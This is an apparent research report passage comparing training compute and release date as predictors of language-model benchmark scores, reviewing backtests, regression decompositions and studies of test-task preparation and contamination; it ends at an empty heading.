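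Release date predicts scores on some benchmarks much better than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared frontier models at the largest computing budget it allowed them for answering. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when every newer model scores higher and 0 when newer models are as likely to score lower as higher. The correlation between release date and success was 0.94 on cybersecurity challenges and 0.87 on the research-level problems of FrontierMath, but only 0.41 on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions. Release date would therefore look like a more obvious variable to control for on a leaderboard of cybersecurity and mathematics benchmarks than on one of medical benchmarks.

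To show that predictive power has shifted from scale to release date, a study would have to include date and the same measure of scale in an older and a newer sample, select the models in both samples the same way, and find that scale contributed less and date more in the newer one. The Hugging Face samples contain thousands of small open models and variants, while Zhu's 96 configurations are mostly recent systems that someone considered worth testing on expensive economic benchmarks. A change in which models researchers study would alter the relative strength of date and size even if the causes of AI progress had stayed the same.

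### What a direct test would report

A direct test would keep one outcome fixed throughout, such as each model's average standardised score or its value on a capability index, and fit

score = a + b × release date + c × log(compute)

to one row per base model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* already puts compute and time effects into the same equation, though for open models without extended reasoning. For the leaderboard, the analyst would report R² for date alone, for compute alone and for both together. These figures give compute's incremental R² and the shared variance that Zhu's explanation relies on. Zhu's paper comes closest to this in a test that predicts economic benchmarks from release timing and scale. The two together account for 46% of the variation in held-out scores, but Zhu enters them as a single block, so their separate contributions remain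 unknown.

The analyst should report an interval for the increment, which could be obtained by resampling base models. If the data include several settings of one model, those settings should enter or leave each resample together. An in-sample increment can't be negative, so its interval can't show whether compute adds anything at all. To test that, the analyst could use the interval around compute's coefficient c or the errors on models left out of the regression. The analyst should also report the correlation between date and compute, because a small increment is hard to interpret without it.

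Even this test would have limited power with Zhu's data. If date accounts for 48% of the variation among 58 distinct models, compute would have to raise R² by about 3.6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and its true contribution would have to be about 6 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Some of the 58 rows may also be the same model at different settings, which would weaken the test further, and models without compute figures may follow a different pattern. Zhu has published the saved leaderboard data and the code, so other researchers could run this regression without retesting any models.

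## Which of the two forecasts benchmark scores better?

Across models of all sizes, training compute forecasts benchmark scores better than release date. Among frontier models, release date does as well or better. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by fitting both predictors to earlier models and testing them on later ones. This is a harder test than the adjustments on Zhu's leaderboard, because the forecaster has to choose a curve before seeing the scores.

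### Forecasts from compute alone

Earlier forecasting studies relied on compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five powers of ten in compute. Epoch AI adjusted each model's compute total, because a model trained on too little text for its size wastes part of its compute. It first estimated each model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its parameters and training tokens. It then calculated how much compute would have reached the same loss with the best balance of parameters and tokens, and called this scaled compute.

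Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to models with lower scaled compute and used them to predict the scores of models with higher scaled compute. For overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points when the forecast extended to ten times the scaled compute of the fitted models. Single tasks were less predictable, with errors below 10% on more than half of them but much larger on some. The test held out models by scale, not date, so a held-out model could be older than some of the models used to fit the curve. It therefore measured how well a forecaster can extrapolate to more compute, not how well they can forecast next year's models.

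Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a weakness in forecasts from raw compute. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way. The first principal component of the scores, their main measure of general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

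capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

The line fitted well, with an R² above 0.9, but each model family had its own θ and ν, so the same compute produced different levels of capability for different developers. When Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to smaller models and used them to predict larger ones across families, raw compute gave much bigger errors than the principal components did.

However, a forecaster can calculate the principal components only for a model that already has scores on other benchmarks. To forecast a model that nobody has trained yet, the forecaster must first predict its capability from something else, such as compute or release date.

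### How the two predictors performed in the same backtest

Pimpale and colleagues compared compute and date on 38 models and the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard. Their measure of compute was scaled pre-training FLOP, which leaves out any training after the initial run. They used an expanding-window backtest, which imitates a forecaster working through the past without looking ahead:

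1. Put the models in order of release.
2. Fit the forecasting curve to the earliest models only.
3. Predict the scores of the next group of models and record the errors.
4. Add that group to the data, fit the curve again and predict the group after it.
5. Continue to the end of the list and combine the errors.

The simplest forecasts went directly from date or compute to a benchmark score. The others took two steps, first predicting a general measure of capability and then using that measure to predict the score. One such measure was the first principal component. Another was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A 400-point lead in Elo corresponds to winning about ten votes for every one lost. With date and Elo, the forecast was a straight line followed by an S-shaped curve:

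Elo = a + b × release date

score = sigmoid(c + d × Elo)

Across all 38 models, the direct forecast from compute had an error of 0.102 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 30% smaller than the 0.146 error of the forecast from release date.

Compute's advantage disappeared at the frontier. The two direct forecasts had nearly equal errors, 0.119 and 0.125, and release date did better in both two-step forecasts. Its error was 0.082 through the principal component, against 0.105 for compute, and 0.095 through Elo, against 0.197 for compute.

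### Why the ranking reverses

A forecast based only on release date gives Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B, released on the same day, the same score on MATH Level 5. Their scores differed by 14 percentage points, so the forecast will miss at least one by 7 points or more. A sample of all models contains many such pairs, and a forecast based on compute can predict a different score for each model in a pair.

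At the frontier, most of these differences in size disappear, and improvements over time matter more. A curve fitted to older models shows what compute achieved with older methods. If developers then get more from the same compute, the curve will predict scores that are too low for newer models. A trend over time already includes the improvement in methods.

The equation from Ruan and colleagues describes the same problem. If newer families tend to have a higher ν, meaning more capability for the same compute, release date will partly reflect that increase, but compute will not. Ruan and colleagues did not test this because they did not use release date as a predictor.

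Another possible reason for compute's poor result with Elo is that Chatbot Arena voters favor clear and helpful answers, and developers teach models much of that style after pre-training. Pre-training FLOP excludes that work, so a small model with good later training could earn a higher rating than a much larger one without it.

### What the comparison leaves open

The frontier errors come from different sets of models. A model is on the frontier by date if it had the best score of any model released up to that point. It is on the frontier by compute if no model with the same compute or less scores higher. The best 3-billion-parameter model could therefore be on the compute frontier without coming near the overall record. Some of the gap between 0.082 and 0.105 may be because one set of models was easier to predict.

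Both sets are also small. A frontier contains only some of the 38 models, and the backtest uses the earliest ones for fitting. Having six benchmarks doesn't make up for this, because their scores are correlated. A few unusual models could change the order of the frontier results, especially where the errors differ by only 0.006.

Pimpale and colleagues never put date and compute into the same forecast, so their results can't show what compute adds to date. Even if compute forecasts were less accurate than date forecasts in every comparison, adding compute to a date forecast could still improve it. For example, if each forecast has a typical error of 0.12 and the two sets of errors are unrelated, averaging the forecasts reduces the typical error to 0.12/√2, or about 0.085. If both forecasts make the same error on every model, averaging them leaves the typical error at 0.12.

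### What happened to the forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used the forecast from date through Elo to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. For each problem, a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and edit files. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with strong elicitation, a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

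The simple-scaffold forecast was far too low. SWE-bench compares models with mini-SWE-agent, a basic loop that gives them a command line and no special tools. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with that scaffold. The entry dates from February 2026, but Anthropic released the model in November 2025.

The other forecast was somewhat too high. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported a score of 80.9% for the same model and called it the state of the art.

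| Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 77.8% | 24 points too low |
| Strong elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

The forecast's largest error was on the value of elicitation. It predicted a 33-point gap between the two set-ups, but the actual gap was about 3 points, apparently because developers had trained models to do well with little help from a scaffold. The higher forecast came true a few months late. Anthropic reported a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

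"Simple scaffold" is a loose description. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Part of the 24-point error may therefore come from these upgrades.

In February 2026 OpenAI also said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which now keeps the benchmark only as an archive, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent. Either the faulty tests reject only some correct solutions, or the models have learned which solutions the tests accept.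 If models remember solutions, the simple-scaffold forecast may have underestimated coding ability by less than 24 points.

None of this shows whether compute would have done better, because both forecasts started from release date and Pimpale and colleagues made no matching forecast from compute.

### Do limits based on compute hold for later models?

The curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to attainable scores offer another way to test how well compute predicts benchmark scores. They estimated the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed, rather than using the highest observed score, because one unusual model can determine the highest score. For example, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model built on the same base reached 8%.

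The estimate comes from quantile regression, which penalises errors unequally. Let r be a model's score minus the height of the curve. The penalty, called the pinball loss, is

0.98 × r if the model lies above the curve

0.02 × |r| if it lies below

The fit penalizes a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models are above it. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly smoothed version of this penalty and an S-shaped curve that never falls as compute increases. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the resulting limits range from 42% on GPQA to 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

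They divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering the quarters from then to March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. If many more than 2% of the later models scored above the old curve, the limit had risen.

The limits stayed stable on GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR (two tests of reasoning). On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many later models exceeded the limit, mostly in the first of the three tests. Training after pre-training also raises scores most on these two benchmarks, while on MMLU-Pro models come close to the limit straight after pre-training. This pattern fits the idea that release date predicts scores better partly because it reflects methods that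 pre-training compute doesn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old limits still held on most tasks. On MATH Level 5, the limits rose mainly for models trained with high compute, with little sign of improvement among models trained with less.

The stability on the other tasks is weaker evidence against release date than it may seem, because each of the three leaderboard tests extends only one quarter ahead, which leaves little time for methods to improve. Many of the later models were also built on older base models. Zhang and colleagues' table of the most common base models lists about 1,115 entries from the final period, and about 1,000 of them used a base model that also appears in an earlier period. A 2025 entry built on Llama 3-8B, for example, still relies on pre-training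 from early 2024, so advances in pre-training could hardly show up in such a sample.

Zhang and colleagues compared their compute curve with one fixed limit for every model, so they did not test compute against date either. On the later models, the share below the limit differed from the intended 98% by an average of 3.6 percentage points with the fixed limit and 2.2 points with the compute curve. Compute therefore improved on using no predictor, but a curve based on date might have done so too.

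A separate analysis of the attainable score came closer to a joint test because it included both parameter count and release time. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The estimated advantage of larger models also grew over the period on both benchmarks. But parameter count is only part of compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than they once did, so some of the improvement at a fixed size comes from extra compute.

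The results for leading closed models also depend on the task. In data on models with known compute, Zhang and colleagues found that the upper limit of GPQA Diamond scores clearly rose with compute, but they found no gain from more compute on MATH Level 5 or a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. A forecast based on compute alone would be reasonably accurate for the science questions and poor for the mathematics.

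### What a forecaster can know in advance

Backtests give compute-based forecasts an advantage because they use the actual compute of the models being predicted, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Someone forecasting scores for next January chooses the date but has to guess how much compute developers will use, usually by extending the trend in compute over time, so the forecast still depends on the date. A wrong guess may add little error. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise by 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, misjudging compute by a factor of two would shift the forecast by about 4 points.

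A bigger obstacle is that many developers never disclose the compute used to train their existing models, whereas release dates are public. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and Elo, which were publicly available for the frontier models they wanted to predict, even though the principal component had given a slightly smaller error (0.082 against 0.095). Forecasting from release date assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate.

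## Why do controlling for compute and controlling for date give different answers?

Controlling for compute and controlling for release date compare different pairs of models. Controlling for compute means comparing an older model with a newer one that took about the same amount of training compute, such as Meta's Llama 2-70B (July 2023, about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP) and Llama 3-8B (April 2024, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP). Most of any gap between their scores must come from changes Meta made in those nine months to the algorithms, the training data or the preparation for particular tests. For finished products, the changes would also include training after the initial run. Controlling for date means comparing a large and a small model from the same period, such as Llama 3-70B and Llama 3-8B. Meta used much the same methods for both, so the gap between their scores mostly reflects scale.

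Comparisons at equal compute often compare one year's flagship models with a later year's small ones. For example, GPT-3 was OpenAI's flagship in 2020, while Llama 3-8B, trained with more than twice as much compute, was the smaller of the two Llama 3 models. These comparisons also miss some kinds of progress. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that Llama 3-8B performs about as well as Llama 2-70B. The two models used similar amounts of training compute, so controlling for compute shows almost no gain, even though the newer model has about a ninth of the parameters and costs much less to run.

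Comparing models released at the same date has a different weakness, because developers with more compute may also have better staff and data. The gain from scale may also change over time, in which case a regression covering several years gives only an average.

### Time acts through compute and through methods

Time affects benchmark scores through two causal paths. Budgets grow and chips get cheaper over time, so developers train models with more compute. Methods also improve, including data and post-training. Compute and methods each affect the score directly.

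Release date predicts a model's score only because it indicates how much compute and which methods were available. Waiting a year to release a finished model would not change its score on the same test.

Scores rise over time partly because newer models are trained with more compute. Controlling for compute removes that part of the increase, so the date coefficient measures only the progress that came from better methods. An analyst should leave compute out of the regression to estimate how fast AI models are improving, and include it to estimate how fast they would improve if compute stayed constant.

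Controlling for date removes the benefit of better methods from the slope on compute, as long as models released at the same time use equally good methods.

A realistic diagram needs more arrows. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add one from compute to test preparation, because a larger training dataset may contain more material that resembles the test. The effect of scale estimated from models released at the same date would then include that preparation. The developer also matters, because few companies could afford 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 but many could by 2024. If the later entrants were less skilled, newer models at that level of compute would come from weaker developers on average, and the date coefficient would understate the improvement in methods.

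### What changes when a regression leaves one predictor out

Suppose a regression with both predictors gives a coefficient c for the logarithm of compute and d for date in years. In these units, the earlier equations for standardised coefficients give the slope that each predictor has when the analyst drops the other:

slope on compute alone = c + d × (years per power of ten of compute)

slope on date alone = d + c × (powers of ten of compute per year)

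The quantity in brackets is the slope from regressing the omitted predictor on the remaining one. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias, but whether it is an error depends on the question. When scores are regressed on date alone, the added term is progress that came through compute, which belongs in the total trend. If compute is the only predictor, the slope includes progress that came through methods, which more compute would not have produced.

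An invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose that scores follow

log-odds = constant + 0.8 × log₁₀(compute) + 0.5 × years

and that frontier compute grows by exactly 0.7 powers of ten a year. The log-odds of frontier models then rise by 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06 a year. A regression on date alone gives this slope, which is correct for the total trend. It is enough to raise a score from 50% to 74% in one year.

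Compute takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 years to grow tenfold, so a regression on compute alone gives a slope of 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.43 = 1.51. An analyst who treated that slope as the effect of compute would expect ten times the compute to raise a score from 50% to 82%. The score would actually rise to 69%, because nearly half of the slope comes from better methods developers found while compute was growing.

In a broader sample with many small models, the same coefficients produce different slopes. Suppose that in this sample compute rises by only 0.2 powers of ten a year, and release date is 0.3 years later for each power of ten of compute. (The two figures are not reciprocals because the points no longer lie on a line.) The slope on date alone then falls from 1.06 to 0.66, and the slope on compute alone falls from 1.51 to 0.95.

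### Why the frontier trend cannot settle the split

The regression with both predictors avoids these problems only if compute and date vary separately. On the exact frontier path, every pair of coefficients that satisfies

0.7 × compute coefficient + date coefficient = 1.06

predicts the same score for every model. Three such pairs give very different accounts of progress:

| Compute coefficient | Date coefficient | Yearly gain through compute | Compute's share of the gain | Score after two years without compute growth, starting at 50% |
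|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 26% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 53% | 73% |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 79% | 61% |

If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, all three pairs predict a score of 89% after two years. They also have the same errors and the same R² on past frontier models. A compute coefficient of 0 with a date coefficient of 1.06 would fit equally well, and so would a compute coefficient of 1.51 with a date coefficient of 0. Adding more models on the same path would not show which pair is right, because all of the pairs would fit those models equally well.

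Real frontier models deviate from the path, often only slightly. If a model has twice the compute that its date predicts, and the trend implies a score of 50%, the three pairs predict 53%, 56% and 59%. Differences in data quality or test set-up could easily move a score by that much. Estimating compute's share of progress therefore requires models well off the frontier path, or assumptions from outside the data.

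Scaling laws often predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, and they can have the same problem when the two rise together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares laws fitted to inputs that rise together with laws fitted to inputs that vary separately. For the widely used Chinchilla law, R² on held-out data was 0.69 with the first kind of fit and 0.85 with the second. For the older Kaplan law, it was about zero and 0.87 in one comparison.

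### What the date effect contains

The date coefficient includes everything that differs between older and newer models of equal compute, such as the age of their training data, though it is often read as a measure of better algorithms. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models did worse when their training data and the test came from different years, especially when the test was newer. A recent benchmark can therefore make old models look worse than a test from their own period would, which increases the apparent gain over time. This mismatch in years had a stronger effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters than on one with 20 million, so it can also distort the estimated advantage of size.

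Another part of the date effect is compute that the analyst has not counted. Reasoning models use extra compute while they answer, and training compute doesn't include it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* excludes these models for that reason. A regression that included them would probably attribute part of their gain to date, because they are recent.

Developers also prepare newer models better for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from training on the actual test questions, which researchers agree is wrong. A developer may add question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) automates this choice by ranking web documents by their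 similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents resembled the examples only moderately, so a developer can prepare a model this way without copying the test.

### How much of the date effect was test preparation?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this part of the date effect by giving older and newer models the same preparation. They used 56 base models, which are models without later training as assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fitted

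score = chance level + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × newer

where "newer" is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one. Below the threshold, an older model scores no better than a guess. Above it, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute, so it is a date effect in its simplest form. The researchers chose November 2023 because technical reports from about that time began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training.

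θ was 0.073 (7.3 percentage points) on MMLU and 0.191 (19.1 points) on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. Both gaps were statistically significant.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a small, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Both gaps then shrank to about half a percentage point and were no longer significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if newer models had already seen similar material.

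The same procedure reduced the gap on five harder benchmarks, but by very different amounts:

| Benchmark | Advantage of newer models at equal compute (points) | Size of gap after the same fine-tuning (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
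| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |

The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match for some of these tests. Most of its multiple-choice examples had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. They suggest a similar formatting mismatch on MATH Level 5, but better pre-training could also explain some of the remaining advantage there.

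### Why preparation is a plausible explanation

A gap can close after fine-tuning for reasons other than unequal preparation, such as training settings that suit the older models better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this on MMLU by picking the best learning rate for each newer model while leaving the older models' settings unchanged. The estimated gap moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points and remained insignificant.

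The gap can also be created artificially by fine-tuning copies of older models. These copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' advantage. Further fine-tuning of both groups again removed the difference.

The most specific evidence came from changing the format of the questions. ARC Challenge tests school science and HellaSwag tests common sense. The usual method on both is to check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage under that method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU reduced the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8, which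 was not significant. Better knowledge of the material should have produced a lead in both formats, so much of the lead seems to have come from skill at multiple-choice questions.

The evidence is weaker on mathematics. In a separate analysis based on their causal diagram, the researchers estimated how much newer models gained from factors other than test preparation and compute. On MMLU the estimate was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which makes a large effect unlikely. On GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, it was 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with an effect of about 6 points in either direction.

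Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as the style of the test. The disappearance of the GSM8K gap shows that a small amount of extra training can give older models the advantage newer ones had, but that advantage may still have been useful outside the benchmark.

The date split may partly reflect which developers released models in each period. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also divided the models into those trained mainly on English and those trained on English and Chinese. At equal compute, the bilingual group scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed those gaps too. The researchers treat this as support for their method, since models can differ in preparation for reasons other than release date. But the result also means that a coefficient for "newer" can include differences between groups of developers.

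Preparing all the models in the same way also made compute a better predictor. Among the older models, a linear fit of MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute had an R² of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. On GSM8K, R² rose from 0.52 to 0.86 after 320,000 examples. The fit improved partly because small models stopped guessing, which removed the flat part of the curve. The compute at which MMLU scores rose above chance fell from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Unequal preparation can therefore inflate the date effect and hide part of the relation between compute and scores in the same dataset.

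### Does the result hold for later models?

The newest models in the sample date from June 2024, and none used more than about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP in training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used roughly 600 times as much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and got similar results, but the sample ends before reasoning models appeared. A near-zero gap between two groups of models from 2021 to 2024 therefore can't show that methods contributed little to progress in 2025 or 2026.

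The test is also hard to extend to today's leading models, because outside researchers usually cannot fine-tune closed models as they can open ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) warn that suitable training data may be expensive or unavailable, and that it could be difficult to correct for preparation a developer did on private data.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later extended equal preparation to 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each one. The average Kendall rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Unequal preparation therefore affects many more benchmarks than MMLU and GSM8K. But this result doesn't show whether newer models keep an advantage at equal compute,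 because rankings could become more consistent either way.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the idea to models with additional training in mathematical reasoning. It compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with variants that developers had built from it, which all have the same pre-training compute because they share that base model. In the published results, the variants scored 27 percentage points higher on average than the base model.

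To equalise preparation, Wang and Heckel gave each model a short course of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The training began with one solved problem. The model then worked on the benchmark's questions without the official answers and earned a reward when its answer agreed with the majority of its attempts. After this, the average gap almost disappeared. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, models did nearly as well on questions left out of the training as on those included, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the smaller gap.

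One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead. Some later training therefore adds an advantage that test preparation cannot reproduce. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems may itself improve reasoning. The comparison covers models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and provides little evidence about the much longer reasoning training of frontier models.

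Other experiments show that preparing a model for a single benchmark can still raise its score substantially. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Olmo 3 on worked solutions to MuSR murder mysteries raised its score on them from 66% to as much as 87%. Reworked versions of the mysteries helped almost as much as exact copies. The model's scores on six other benchmarks did not fall, so checking for losses elsewhere would not have revealed the preparation. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), fine-tuning improved the targeted coding task in all six settings but did not consistently improve other coding tasks.

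These experiments show what preparation can do, but they don't measure how much of it the developers of leading models have done. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the limits on attainable scores, looked for contamination in frontier models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence of it. That makes leaked questions a less likely explanation for those scores, but it doesn't rule out broader preparation, because a developer can train a model on thousands of other competition problems without using any from AIME 2025.

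## How much of the gain in capability has been attributed to compute?

Published estimates run from about a third of the gain to more than all of it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson (February 2026), gives the highest, attributing to compute more than the whole rise in the best MMLU-Pro score between 2023 and early 2025. The share can exceed 100% because another part of the sum is negative. The lowest follows from a late 2025 regression by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which implies that about two thirds of the yearly gain on a capability index would have continued without any growth in compute.

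### What explains the differences among 809 models?

Mertens and colleagues collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models without extended reasoning that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They corrected the scores for guessing, converted them to log-odds and fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period effect has one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. It represents shared progress, meaning better methods that spread across the field. The developer effect represents a company's own methods, and the remainder is what is specific to one model.

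In a Shapley decomposition, which averages each predictor's contribution over every order in which the predictors can be added, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in log-odds. Period and developer together account for another 21%, and 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Shared progress accounts for only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample.

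Fine-tuned variants of old models may lower that last figure. The leaderboard includes 770 entries built on 211 base models, and a Llama 2 variant uploaded in 2025 makes the newest period look less efficient.

### Why variation between models is not growth over time

The 32% is the share of the differences in score between models, including models from the same month, that is attributed to compute, not the share of progress that compute produced. In this dataset, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. That spread creates large differences in score within any single period, even without progress over time.

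Shared progress raises every model in a period by the same amount, so it explains none of the differences within that period. It also explains almost none of the difference between the second and third periods, because their estimated effects are nearly equal (0.70 and 0.69, relative to the first).

Growth depends on how much each factor changed between two dates. The shared progress of 0.69 log-odds has the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, since 10^(0.69/0.789) ≈ 7.5. The best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold, so compute contributed more to the growth than shared progress did. If it had grown only 7.5-fold, the two would have contributed equally, but the shares of variation among the 809 models would hardly have changed.

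Mertens and colleagues also report that compute's share of the top score rose from 77% in the first period to 88% in the last. Their abstract presents this as 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. The two percentages are shares of each model's score, not of the growth from one score to the other, and they depend on the compute level from which counting starts. Calculations made for this report from the paper's published coefficients reproduce both figures if counting starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the range in the paper's charts, but give 52% and 81% if it starts at 10²² FLOP.

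### From Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5

An appendix to the paper does split the growth. It compares the best model of the first period, Llama 2-70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After the correction for guessing, their scores are 30.2% and 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 log-odds:

- compute: +2.9
- shared progress: +0.7
- developer (OpenAI instead of Meta): +0.3
- model-specific remainder: −1.3

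The rounded parts of the gain add up to 2.6. The first part, 2.9, is the slope multiplied by the assumed growth in compute from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP (0.789 × 3.7). Because this part is larger than the total, compute can account for about 115% of the gain.

The negative part comes from both models. Working back from the coefficients, Llama 2-70B scored about 0.9 log-odds higher than its compute, period and developer predict, while GPT-4.5 scored about 0.5 lower. Both were chosen because they had the top score, and such models normally score higher than predicted, so GPT-4.5's shortfall is odd. Either a tenfold increase in compute raises scores less at the largest scale, or GPT-4.5 used less compute than the paper assumes.

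### Does compute buy less at the frontier?

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to the major developers' models alone, and then separately to the smaller and larger halves of those models. In the paper's regression table, the slope is 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger, which suggests that it depends on model size.

The next table repeats the frontier calculation with different coefficients but the same two models, scores and compute figures. Only the first row is a published result, and the others are recalculations.

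| Models in the regression | Slope per tenfold compute | Compute | Shared progress | Developer | Remainder | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | +2.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.3 | 7.5 |
| Major developers (122) | 0.885 | +3.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| Their larger models (61) | 0.467 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.7 | 51 |

With the slope for larger models, compute accounts for 68% of the gain instead of 115%, but it is still the biggest part.

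The efficiency factor is the multiple of compute that would have matched the shared progress, and estimates of it range from about 2 to 51. Little of the increase from 7.5 to 51 reflects faster progress, since the period effect rises only from 0.69 to 0.80. The factor is ten raised to the power of the period effect divided by the slope, so it grows quickly as the slope falls. When extra compute adds less capability, it takes more compute to match a given improvement in methods.

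All of these slopes are imprecise. The standard error on the full-sample slope is 0.192, so the 95% interval for compute's contribution is about 1.5 to 4.3 log-odds, even if the compute figures are exactly right. The larger-model estimates are based on 61 models from a few developers.

### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

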